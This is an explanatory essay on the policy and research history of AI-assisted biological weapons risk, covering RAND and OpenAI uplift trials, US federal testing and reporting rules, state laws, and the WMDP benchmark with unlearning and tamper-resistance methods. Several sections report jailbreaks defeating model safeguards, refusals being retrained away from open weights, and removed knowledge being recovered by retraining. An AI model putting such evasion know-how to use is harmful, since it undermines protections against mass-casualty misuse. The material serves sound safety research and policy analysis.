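An effect as large as 0.8 standard deviations would put the average person with the model above about 79% of the people without it, if scores follow a bell curve. If GPT-4's real effect had been half that size, a trial like this would have missed it about seven times in ten. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. The correction for multiple tests made smaller effects even harder to detect.

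For RAND's four teams without a model and eight with one, the formula gives

2.8 × √(1/4 + 1/8) ≈ 1.7

This approximation is slightly too optimistic for so few teams, and an exact calculation gives about 1.9 standard deviations. RAND's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points within groups, so the trial could reliably detect an improvement only if the models raised the average by about 1.7 points, from 3.5 to 5.2.

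Mouton and colleagues gave a lower estimate of the smallest change they could have detected, about 1.0 point. That is roughly the smallest observed gap that would have been statistically significant, so they would have missed a true effect of that size about half the time. They also estimated that they would need ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22 points. By the formula above, they would need almost 600 teams, or nearly fifty times as many.

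The 95% confidence interval for RAND's result, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 1.25 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. A plan at the internet-only average would have needed another 3.5 points to count as satisfactory, so these models were unlikely to turn a typical plan into a workable one, though a modest benefit remained possible.

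### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

A test with a 5% threshold gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real effect. Twenty unrelated tests therefore have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups, which makes 50 tests. Correcting for all 50 would lower the threshold from 5% to 0.1%.

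OpenAI found no statistically significant differences after correcting for multiple tests. It noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the company had tested only that measure, because no correction would have been needed.

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had testified beside Altman, argued that the footnote contained the real result. In his view, the correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and then report whichever succeeds. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that a language model makes people more accurate, so it needed only one test. He thought OpenAI had underreported the risk, probably by accident.

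He had a good case, partly because the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when measures tend to rise and fall together, as accuracy and completeness probably do. OpenAI itself wrote that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false positives, while in this field a missed danger could do much more harm. It wanted the study to work as a "tripwire" for dangerous models, which calls for a sensitive test.

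But Marcus chose total accuracy as the main test after seeing the results, which the correction is meant to guard against even when the choice is sensible. OpenAI's write-up treats accuracy as one of five measures and does not mention choosing it as the main one beforehand. Marcus called for a new trial with more experts, which could avoid the problem if its main test were chosen in advance.

Some of his other arguments were weaker. He noted that on all five tasks more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coin tosses all landing heads, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include better researchers, it would tend to lead on every task, so the five results are not independent. He also noted that on one task four of 25 experts reached that score with the model, compared with one of 25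 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that favorable to it about 17% of the time.

The trial is best read as suggestive evidence that GPT-4 without refusals helped experts a little. Even if the statistical questions were settled, it would still be unclear whether an increase of 0.88 points matters, because nobody knew how much better an answer had to be to make an attack more likely. OpenAI tried using 8 out of 10 as a threshold for concern, but admitted that it did not know where the threshold should be.

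### The case that the alarm had lacked evidence

People who had doubted the warnings of 2023 could now cite two controlled trials. In these trials, people with a chatbot did not do clearly better than people with only a search engine, at least when they already knew some biology and used the models of 2023. The results did not clearly support the argument by Gopal and colleagues that chatbots help by assembling scattered facts.

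OpenAI also found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected, after watching a hundred people look for it. This supports what Zuckerberg had told senators in September. Since biological attacks are nonetheless rare, OpenAI inferred that access to laboratories and expertise was more likely to be the bottleneck. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 biological attacks among the 209,706 attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, or about one in 5,800, and the median death toll of the biological attacks was zero.

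Critics of RAND's role in the executive order would have expected its study to find an effect, which makes its finding of no effect more credible. An organization that wanted only to raise alarm would have had little reason to publish that result.

In January 2024, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, issued *Risks of AIxBio*, a staff paper that did not necessarily represent its official position. The paper cited RAND and concluded that language models "do not significantly increase the risk" of a biological weapon because they add nothing to what is already on the internet. The staff had no current concern about experts using language models, although experts gained the most in OpenAI's trial. They acknowledged that there were few empirical studies, but still advised developers to think about guardrails before the models became more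 sophisticated.

In February, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a more general version of the argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They proposed that a full analysis of any misuse risk should:

1. identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defenses;
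4. give evidence of marginal risk;
5. consider how easily society could defend against the added risk;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied this test to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete, though they added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed. The biological example was Gopal and colleagues' study of Llama 2, which omitted several steps, including assessing the existing risk and giving evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues did find considerable marginal risk when they applied the test to open image models that people use to make sexual images of others without their consent.

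For biology, they cited the RAND and OpenAI trials as evidence that language models do not significantly increase access to dangerous information. They thought the better defenses might come at stages after someone has the information. Their claim about access is a reasonable summary of the trials' average results, but it is weaker support for their position on open models, because most participants who had a model used one with its safeguards on, and anyone can remove those from an open model. Only the experts in OpenAI's trial used a model without refusals, and they had the largest gains.

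By December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had reviewed the published trials in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They concluded that the evidence did not support the popular concerns, but left the question open for future models. They also noted that Gryphon Scientific had been involved in most of the studies. It supplied two of RAND's eight judges and wrote OpenAI's tasks and marking schemes, so those two trials were not fully independent of each other. The review itself may have been biased, since several of its authors worked for companies that develop language models.

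### Why the forecast remained open

Amodei had warned the Senate about the models of 2025 and 2026. A trial that finds little or no benefit from a 2023 model is consistent with that forecast but does not support it, because a single measurement cannot show a trend. Testing the forecast required repeating the trials with newer models.

Mouton and colleagues made clear that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker, so they could not tell whether the next generation would close the gap or none ever would. They wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND was less careful in its publicity. It said in the title of its press release that current AI "does not meaningfully increase" the risk of a biological attack, and it told policymakers in a newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024),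 that existing models were not capable of helping. Walsh thought such wording might overstate the results, since RAND had tested only whether people could write a plan.

Seven months later, Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) reported that experts from OpenAI and RAND, among others, believed "today's" language models did not increase the risk. The published trials had tested models from the summer of 2023, and companies had since released stronger ones.

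News coverage of OpenAI's trial mostly repeated the company's conclusion that GPT-4 gave "at most" a mild uplift. Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024) is one example. Gizmodo connected the study to the executive order and suggested that OpenAI was under pressure from policymakers and wanted to ease their concerns. The order probably did not require the trial, because GPT-4 seems to have fallen well below its reporting threshold. OpenAI presented the work as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for severe risks. The order may still have given OpenAI a reason to publish, but the timing alone is not enough to establish that.

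Repeating such trials was difficult. OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, according to Walsh, and also had to pay for background checks and secure facilities. Every new trial would teach another group of people about biological threats, which was one reason OpenAI limited the number of participants to 100. Walsh also saw a problem in deciding who should run the trials. A company that tests its own product has a conflict of interest, but an outside group may not be able to get a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

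Larger trials with newer models came in 2025 and 2026. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about newer models. They argued that safety assessments had overestimated tacit knowledge as a barrier and had relied on inadequate tests.

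## Federal testing and reporting after the order, 2024 to 2026

In the same weeks that RAND and OpenAI published their trials, the Commerce Department began collecting information from AI developers under Executive Order 14110. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. The Defense Production Act required them to answer. Almost everything else that federal agencies asked of AI developers about biological weapons, then and later, was voluntary.

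### The survey and the proposed rule

By September, major developers and suppliers of computing power had sent in their first answers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The answers are confidential, and the Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense. Outsiders therefore can't tell which biological tests the companies reported, or whether any company strengthened its refusals because officials would read the results.

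The order called for continuing reports, so the bureau proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. A company would have had to email the bureau every quarter if it planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or to acquire a very large computing cluster, within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about the subjects in the order, including red-team results and what the company had done to improve them, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

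The bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. It thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. If all 15 had to report, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two months of one employee's time.

The law behind the rule required the bureau to justify it as a matter of military supply. Most of the bureau's explanation concerns manufacturers of military equipment, sensors and cybersecurity software, who might build AI models into their products and would need them to be reliable. Biology comes up in a separate argument, that the defense industry must prepare for foreign adversaries and non-state actors who use AI to develop weapons. Officials wrote that red-team results would help them decide whether to invest in countering dangerous capabilities or "to ensure that adequate safeguards are in place".

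Officials had now given checking safeguards as a reason for collecting the results, a reason absent from the order's reporting section. However, they did not define an adequate safeguard, and the rule would have let them ask questions but not block a release. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security called the information vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability", although the rule contained no such standards.

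The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024 in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and the department had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the order two months later.

### Which models crossed the thresholds

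In September 2024, the bureau wrote that the general threshold of 10^26 operations was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". Published figures support this. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which it released that July, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

or 38% of the threshold.

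However, the duty applied to training, so a model could count before anyone outside the company had used it. Elon Musk's xAI finished the main stage of training Grok 3 in early January 2025, about two weeks before the revocation, and Epoch AI later estimated that its training used well over 10^26 operations. At least one general model therefore probably crossed the threshold while the order was in force, but no model publicly available at the time is known to have done so.

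Developers of biological models had already passed their lower threshold of 10^23 operations. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, announced a protein model called ESM3 in June 2024 and said it had used about 10^24 operations to train it, ten times the threshold. But the bureau began with the higher threshold, which almost no one had reached. Its proposed rule left biological models out, and the bureau said it would deal with them in a separate survey.

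When NIST asked for advice that autumn, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) suggested keeping a compute threshold and adding two other grounds for scrutinizing a biological model: the developer's own claims that it had worrying capabilities, and training on highly sensitive biological data. Either could catch a small model trained on dangerous data, which a compute threshold would miss.

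### What NIST asked developers to show

The order had also directed NIST to write guidance for red-teaming. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a new office within NIST, published the first draft in July 2024. The draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also known as NIST AI 800-1, covers steps from anticipating misuse to disclosing how a company manages it. It came closer than any other federal document that year to defining robust refusal.

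Under the draft, a developer that wanted to claim attackers were unlikely to misuse its model should first "verify that an adequately resourced red team is unable to misuse the model". The institute added several conditions to make the test demanding:

- The testers should be outside experts, independent of the developer, whose incentives don't conflict with breaking the safeguards.
- The developer should compare their skills, time and resources with those of a real attacker. If the testers had less, it could make up for this by giving them more access or dividing a hard task into easier parts.
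- They should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would.
- The developer should state how long the result was meant to hold, since attackers would learn of any jailbreak that became public in that time.

Altman's 99% refusal figure would not have met this test, because the institute asked whether a capable, persistent group could succeed at all. The draft also advised developers to gather reliable evidence that their safeguards worked before relying on them.

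Besides refusal training, the safeguards that the institute listed included leaving hazardous biological data out of training, blocking dangerous requests with classifiers, limiting who could use a model, and abandoning a model that nothing else could make safe. The draft's goal was resistance to misuse, so a model that answered every question but lacked dangerous biological knowledge could pass as easily as one that had the knowledge and always refused to share it.

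The institute also supplied the baseline that the order lacked, advising developers to estimate how much a model would help an attacker compared with other resources available to them. It cited RAND's trial and the paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. A second draft, US AISI's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), explicitly limited its scope to this marginal risk.

In the second draft, the institute relaxed its advice on red-teaming. It advised developers to "evaluate whether" a well-resourced team could misuse the model, and it removed the sentence that had tied any claim of safety to the team's failure. The institute described the draft as "voluntary guidelines" and let organizations pursue its objectives as they saw fit. It acknowledged that some objectives might be difficult to achieve fully with existing science. It called safeguards "often underdeveloped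 and brittle" because models trained to decline harmful requests would often comply if someone reworded the request.

That concession makes the softer wording understandable. If no developer could pass the July test with a capable model, applying the test strictly would have meant releasing no capable models, and an advisory document was unlikely to achieve that. The drawback was that a company could now follow the advice, find that its red team succeeded, and still decide for itself that the remaining risk was acceptable.

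The institute added a suggestion to test the same model with its safeguards, without them, and inside the finished product. This was a clear improvement because comparing the first two results shows how much the safeguards accomplish, which the order's reporting rules had left unclear. The second draft also had an appendix on chemical and biological misuse.

Neither draft was binding, but the order would have given the guidance some legal weight, because companies were eventually supposed to report the results of tests based on it. If NIST had finished its guidance and Commerce its rule, a developer above the threshold would probably have had to tell the government whether a serious attempt to get past its safeguards had succeeded, but it would still have been free to release the model.

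### Homeland Security and the open models

The order had asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend how to regulate AI models that posed CBRN risks, which left open the possibility of mandatory guardrails. The department completed its report in April 2024 and released it in June. It warned that AI could, over time, make CBRN attacks more accessible or more likely to succeed, and that weaknesses in existing chemical and biological security rules could increase the danger. The department favored closer cooperation among agencies, developers and scientists, and no binding requirement for guardrails followed.

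On July 30, 2024, a few days after NIST's first draft, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report on open-weight models. The NTIA is the Commerce agency that advises the president on internet policy. Users can train away an open-weight model's refusals, but the NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open models or to rule out future restrictions. It proposed that the government collect evidence about the risks, judge whether they had become serious enough to act on, and be ready to act if they had. Like Kapoor and colleagues, it assessed open models by their marginal risk.

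The two Commerce documents are in some tension. US AISI wanted red teams to consider every level of access an attacker might have, including possession of the model's weights. Gopal and colleagues had cheaply removed Llama 2's safeguards, so refusals were unlikely to pass a test at that level. A developer who wanted to publish a model's weights would have had to show that the model lacked dangerous knowledge or that attackers had no use for it. The NTIA recommended no restrictions on publishing weights for the time being.

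Both positions are consistent if the open models of 2024 added little to what people could already find on the internet, because US AISI asked only for safeguards in proportion to the risk. They would conflict once an open model gave novices substantial help. The NTIA proposed monitoring for that change, which works only if officials notice it before a company publishes the weights, since nobody can recall them afterward.

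### Testing models before release

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give US AISI access to new models before and after release. The first published results concerned an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22. US AISI and its British counterpart ran separate tests of the model's biological, cyber and software abilities and of its safeguards, and gave Anthropic their findings before release. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) described this as the first time the two institutes had shared results from parallel tests.

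The biological tests measured skill at research tasks such as working with DNA and protein sequences. They had no comparison group, so they could not measure uplift. For the safeguard tests, the American team tried publicly available jailbreaks, and in most cases the model gave answers that its safeguards should have prevented. US AISI (2024) judged the answers with an automated grader, a language model given written instructions.

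Anthropic released the model anyway, as the agreement allowed. Whether this was careless depends on what the jailbreaks could extract. If the model knew little that would help an attacker, its weak refusals did little harm. Controlled trials of older models had found no clear benefit, but nobody had published such a trial for this model. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* argued that the results revealed "significant shortcomings" in both biology and safeguards. It was right about the safeguards, which had failed against publicly available methods, but the biology scores were better evidence that the model was a capable research assistant than that it was dangerous.

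The two institutes published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model, including its biological abilities, in December. A third effort covered the practical work that the trials of early 2024 had left out. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reported that researchers at the federal Los Alamos National Laboratory had been working with OpenAI since July to assess how GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks, including keeping cells alive, separating a sample in a centrifuge and introducing foreign genetic material into an organism. Pannu and colleagues considered this one of only "a handful of efforts" and urged governments to decide what adequate testing and mitigation would involve.

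### The national security memorandum

On October 24, 2024, President Biden gave the testing program firmer instructions in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The memorandum named US AISI as developers' main contact in the government and directed it to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The institute had 180 days to do this, and the tests were to include whether the models could speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons. The memorandum bound federal agencies, but testing was voluntary for companies and "subject to private sector cooperation".

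Biden's memorandum also directed US AISI to write guidance on "how to test the efficacy of safety and security mitigations" and to report to the president at least once a year. In each report, the institute had to summarize the findings of its assessments and state whether it thought mitigation was necessary and whether the mitigations worked. These reports would have given the president a federal judgment on mitigations that the executive order had only required companies to describe.

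Classified testing was further along for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. The memorandum gave the Energy Department 180 days to complete an initial nuclear and radiological evaluation of a frontier model. For chemical and biological threats, agencies had 210 days to write a roadmap for future evaluations, and the Energy Department had 270 days to set up a pilot project. The roadmap had to include safeguards to keep the evaluations from being mistaken for weapons development. The order's temporary rule on red-team results had listed biology first, but the government was still planning its own classified biological tests.

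All of these deadlines fell between April and July 2025, after Biden had left office.

### Revocation, and what survived it

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. Three days later, he ordered officials to review what agencies had done under it and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI. Commerce no longer had instructions to collect reports from developers, but an older executive order still gave it a general power to survey industry under the Defense Production Act. A later administration could therefore send out the same questions without a new law.

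The voluntary work lasted longer. NIST kept the second draft of its guidance open for comment until March 15, according to US AISI's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed US AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he kept biosecurity, chemical weapons and cybersecurity among the risks the center would evaluate.

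CAISI also continued to test safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the two governments' testers had "materially improved the security of our systems". This is weak evidence of how much the testing helped, because a company has reasons to praise officials who might one day regulate it. It is better evidence that federal testers were still attacking a developer's safeguards, with its permission, after the order was revoked.

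CAISI published a more direct measure of refusals in September 2025 by comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Using a common jailbreak, its testers got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The requests were not specifically biological, and the center had an interest in a result that favored American companies. But a federal agency now treated jailbreak resistance as a mark of quality and published scores for it, which no agency had done under the order's reporting rules.

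The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, acknowledged that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens. Its main remedy was stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, including a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. The plan also directed CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including biological ones. It encouraged the release of open-weight models and set no standard for refusals.

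### California and New York

The states went further than the federal government in making developers' promises enforceable. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a demanding safety bill, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill that applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the order's general threshold. Its heaviest requirements apply only to those developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

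These larger companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model will provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon and so contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must also explain how the company judges whether its mitigations are adequate and how it uses outside parties to assess them. The company must follow its framework, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

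The law doesn't set a standard for how well a model must refuse dangerous requests. But a company that promises in its framework that its safeguards will withstand expert red-teaming can face a penalty for releasing a model without meeting that promise. The weakness of this approach is that a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

California also wrote marginal risk into the law. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion resembles the objection that Zuckerberg and 1a3orn made in 2023, and it leaves the same dispute unresolved. A developer could argue that each fact a model supplied was already on the internet, while a prosecutor could reply that no public source had assembled the facts and explained them to a beginner.

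In June 2025, New York lawmakers passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act than the one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including mass casualties from CBRN weapons. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law. The original ban would have been closer to a standard for safeguards, because a developer might have had to withhold a dangerous model if its refusals failed easily.

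### National security review in 2026

In 2026, the Trump administration returned to the idea of reviewing models before release, this time mainly out of concern about hacking. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had alarmed cybersecurity specialists that spring. CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access and Assessment* reports that Trump dropped a planned executive order in mid-May after lobbying by technology leaders. The draft included some compulsory elements and would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model.

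The order he later signed is voluntary for developers. It directs the National Security Agency, the Defense Department and other agencies to develop a benchmark for models' cyber capabilities. If a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model", the government will ask the developer for up to 30 days of access before release. The order states that the arrangement is not a mandatory licensing or clearance requirement. OpenAI's Sam Altman said it "got the balance right", and Anthropic said it looked forward to working with the administration.

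This order covers biology much less than Biden's did. Because the benchmark measures cyber capabilities, a model that was dangerous only in biology might not qualify for the review. CAISI's separate agreements with developers could still cover such a model. By then, the center had added Google, Microsoft and xAI to the companies whose models it could test.

People in the security industry disagreed about how much voluntary review could achieve. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told CPO Magazine that voluntary standards can "gain teeth" once customers, auditors, insurers and government buyers start to expect them. Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck replied, in effect, that none of this had happened yet. He thought the order gave more national security agencies a role but no new legal authority, and that the important question was whether Congress would make government contracts or export approvals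 depend on the review. In March the administration had sent Congress a framework that would override state AI laws it considered burdensome, and he noted that this had not become law.

Kelley's mechanism is plausible for biological safeguards, since NIST's drafts and CAISI's tests already gave buyers something to ask about. But it works best when a failure harms the customer. A bank that buys insecure software may lose money itself, whereas most victims of a biological attack would never have bought anything from the developer.

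Concern about biology had meanwhile spread well beyond the laboratories and researchers who raised it in 2023. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Seventy percent believed that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. The survey measured opinion rather than uplift, and its time frame matches the one Amodei gave the Senate in 2023. Federal review still consisted of voluntary consultations. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Axios that the public needed to know that someone was reviewing the most powerful models for severe national security risks.

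On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord in which the companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and board committees for AI safety. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Like the White House commitments of July 2023, the accord has no legal force.

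## Hazardous biology as a test for safeguards research, 2023 to 2025

Most of the biological tests that developers ran in 2023 were private, so outside researchers trying to improve safeguards had no common way to measure them. In March 2024, more than 50 authors from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and other organizations published a test that anyone could use. The abstract of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) begins by stating that Executive Order 14110 "highlights the risks of large language models (LLMs) empowering malicious actors". The paper's authors included Kevin Esvelt, who had helped bring the concern to the White House, and Anjali Gopal, the lead author of the Llama 2 hackathon study.

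### What the questions measure

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Each has four options, so random guessing should score about 25%. Academics and consultants first worked out how a model might help at each stage of an attack, then wrote questions about the knowledge an attacker would need. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question. The work cost more than $200,000, or about $55 a question.

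Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could help one, because the model may know many separate facts and still be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps. GPT-4 scored 82% on the biology questions, but OpenAI's trial, published two months earlier, had found no statistically significant benefit for people who used it.

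The benchmark doesn't measure uplift either. Li and colleagues acknowledged that some of the biology questions mostly cover knowledge that a low-skilled person can "readily obtain through routine online sources". A skeptic could fairly ask what removing such knowledge from a model achieves. Li and colleagues did answer a related objection, that materials and equipment are the real obstacle to making a biological weapon. They replied that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken that obstacle, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around controls on materials. The second reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on a forecast.

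### Stand-ins for dangerous knowledge

A public test of real weapons knowledge would give attackers something to study. Li and colleagues therefore wrote questions about related knowledge that a model with the dangerous knowledge would probably also have. For example, questions about published research on making pathogens more dangerous stood in for questions about how to create new ones. They expected any method that removed the related knowledge to remove much of the dangerous knowledge too.

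Experts also flagged any questions that seemed sensitive, and the team dropped those immediately. Two more experts then reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the benchmark against US export controls.

The screening removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept private and used to check whether the public questions worked as stand-ins for more sensitive ones. One model scored about the same on both sets, before and after they removed hazardous knowledge from it. This suggests that the public questions are a fair guide to a model's knowledge of somewhat more sensitive facts, although the private questions came from the same project and the check covered only one small model. Nobody could tell from multiple-choice questions alone whether the public questions are also a fair guide to a model's ability to help make a weapon.

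### Removing knowledge from a trained model

Unlearning is an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model rather than train the model to withhold it. Li and colleagues introduced an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU).

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU disrupts the activations on hazardous text and tries to leave them alone on other text:

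1. Keep one copy of the model frozen and make a second copy to change.
2. Choose a layer, and pick a random direction for its activations.
3. Give the second copy passages from hazardous biology papers, and adjust its weights so that its activations move toward a large multiple of the random direction.
4. Give both copies ordinary text from Wikipedia, and penalize the second copy for any difference between its activations and those of the frozen copy.
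5. Repeat for a few hundred batches of text.

Training minimizes the sum

loss = distance from the random target on hazardous text + α × distance from the frozen copy on ordinary text

where each distance is an average of squared differences, and α sets how strongly the method protects ordinary knowledge. For the smallest model, Li and colleagues set α to 1,200. On hazardous text, the later layers receive abnormally large numbers that they can't interpret. The method needs to change only three layers, which makes it cheap.

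The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. General knowledge is the average score on MMLU, a standard test of 57 subjects, including college biology and virology.

| Model | Hazardous biology (WMDP) | General knowledge | College biology | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
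| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

Scores on hazardous knowledge fell most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing, while the average score on general knowledge fell by one or two points. But the loss in virology was large, and two of the three models ended up at about the level of guessing. Virology is only one of 57 subjects, so losing nearly all of it has little effect on the average.

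Part of the problem was the Wikipedia text, which gave RMU little indication of which virology to keep. Li and colleagues had collected ordinary biology papers for this purpose, but found that the method worked better when the text to keep was clearly different from the text to forget. If the two were too similar, the model relearned what it was supposed to forget. The researchers did not try unlearning on chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to the model.

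### How the knowledge came back

Li and colleagues tested RMU against an automated jailbreak. The attack got the original Yi-34B to answer a hazardous biology question in fewer than 50 steps, while the version unlearned with RMU was still producing gibberish after 2,500. This was the only biology question they tried.

When RMU's developers retrained an unlearned model on hacking documents, its cybersecurity score recovered. They conceded that RMU perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They had designed it for companies that keep their weights private, which can apply unlearning as the last step before offering the model to customers. It offers much less protection for open-weight models.

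Biology scores also recovered after retraining. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied RMU to a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which lowered its score on the WMDP biology questions from 70.5% to 31.2%. They then retrained the model in 26 different ways to get the knowledge back, which raised its score to 64.9% on average and so reversed about 86% of the loss.

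### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Tamirisa and colleagues wanted a safeguard that would survive such attacks, so they rehearsed the attacks during training. Their method is called TAR, for tampering attack resistance. They first apply an ordinary safeguard, then repeat the following cycle 750 times:

1. Copy the model and attack the copy by retraining it for 64 steps on hazardous text.
2. Measure how well the attack worked.
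3. Adjust the original model so that the attack would work less well, while penalizing any loss of general ability.

The choice of measurement in the second step mattered. A model rewarded for raising the attacker's error rate learned to spoil only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding the model for staying as uncertain as possible about hazardous text worked much better, because the attacker made little progress at any stage.

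After the same 26 attacks, the TAR model scored 35.2% on the hazardous biology questions, compared with 64.9% for RMU. But its score on general knowledge, excluding subjects close to biosecurity, fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. That drop is nearly as large as the gap between Yi-34B and the much smaller Zephyr-7B in the table above, and a company that had paid to train the larger model would be reluctant to lose that much ability. The average loss across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity was 10.6 points.

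Most of the attacks ran for about 500 steps. TAR was less reliable against some kinds, including retraining that changes only a small part of a model. This is a serious weakness because such retraining is popular for needing little computing power. Tamirisa and colleagues thought later work could easily fix these gaps. However, in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) cite two later studies in which TAR struggled to resist retraining and made models less fluent. They left TAR out of their own experiments because it needed a lot of computing power and was delicate to use.

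### Leaving the documents out

Unlearning and TAR both try to suppress something a model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues, of the research group EleutherAI, the British government's AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested whether it was better to filter the material out of the training data. Soice and colleagues had proposed this in 2023 after the MIT classroom exercise. Testing it is expensive because each version of the filter requires training a new model from scratch.

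The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 hazardous papers that Li and colleagues had collected for WMDP. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the training data, passed. In the second stage, a small classifier trained partly on expert-labeled documents could examine the rest and decide which to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

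The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had caught. This was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage that used more specialized text. With the classifier, the share removed from the final stage fell to 5.0%, because the classifier judged nearly half of the documents caught there to be harmless.

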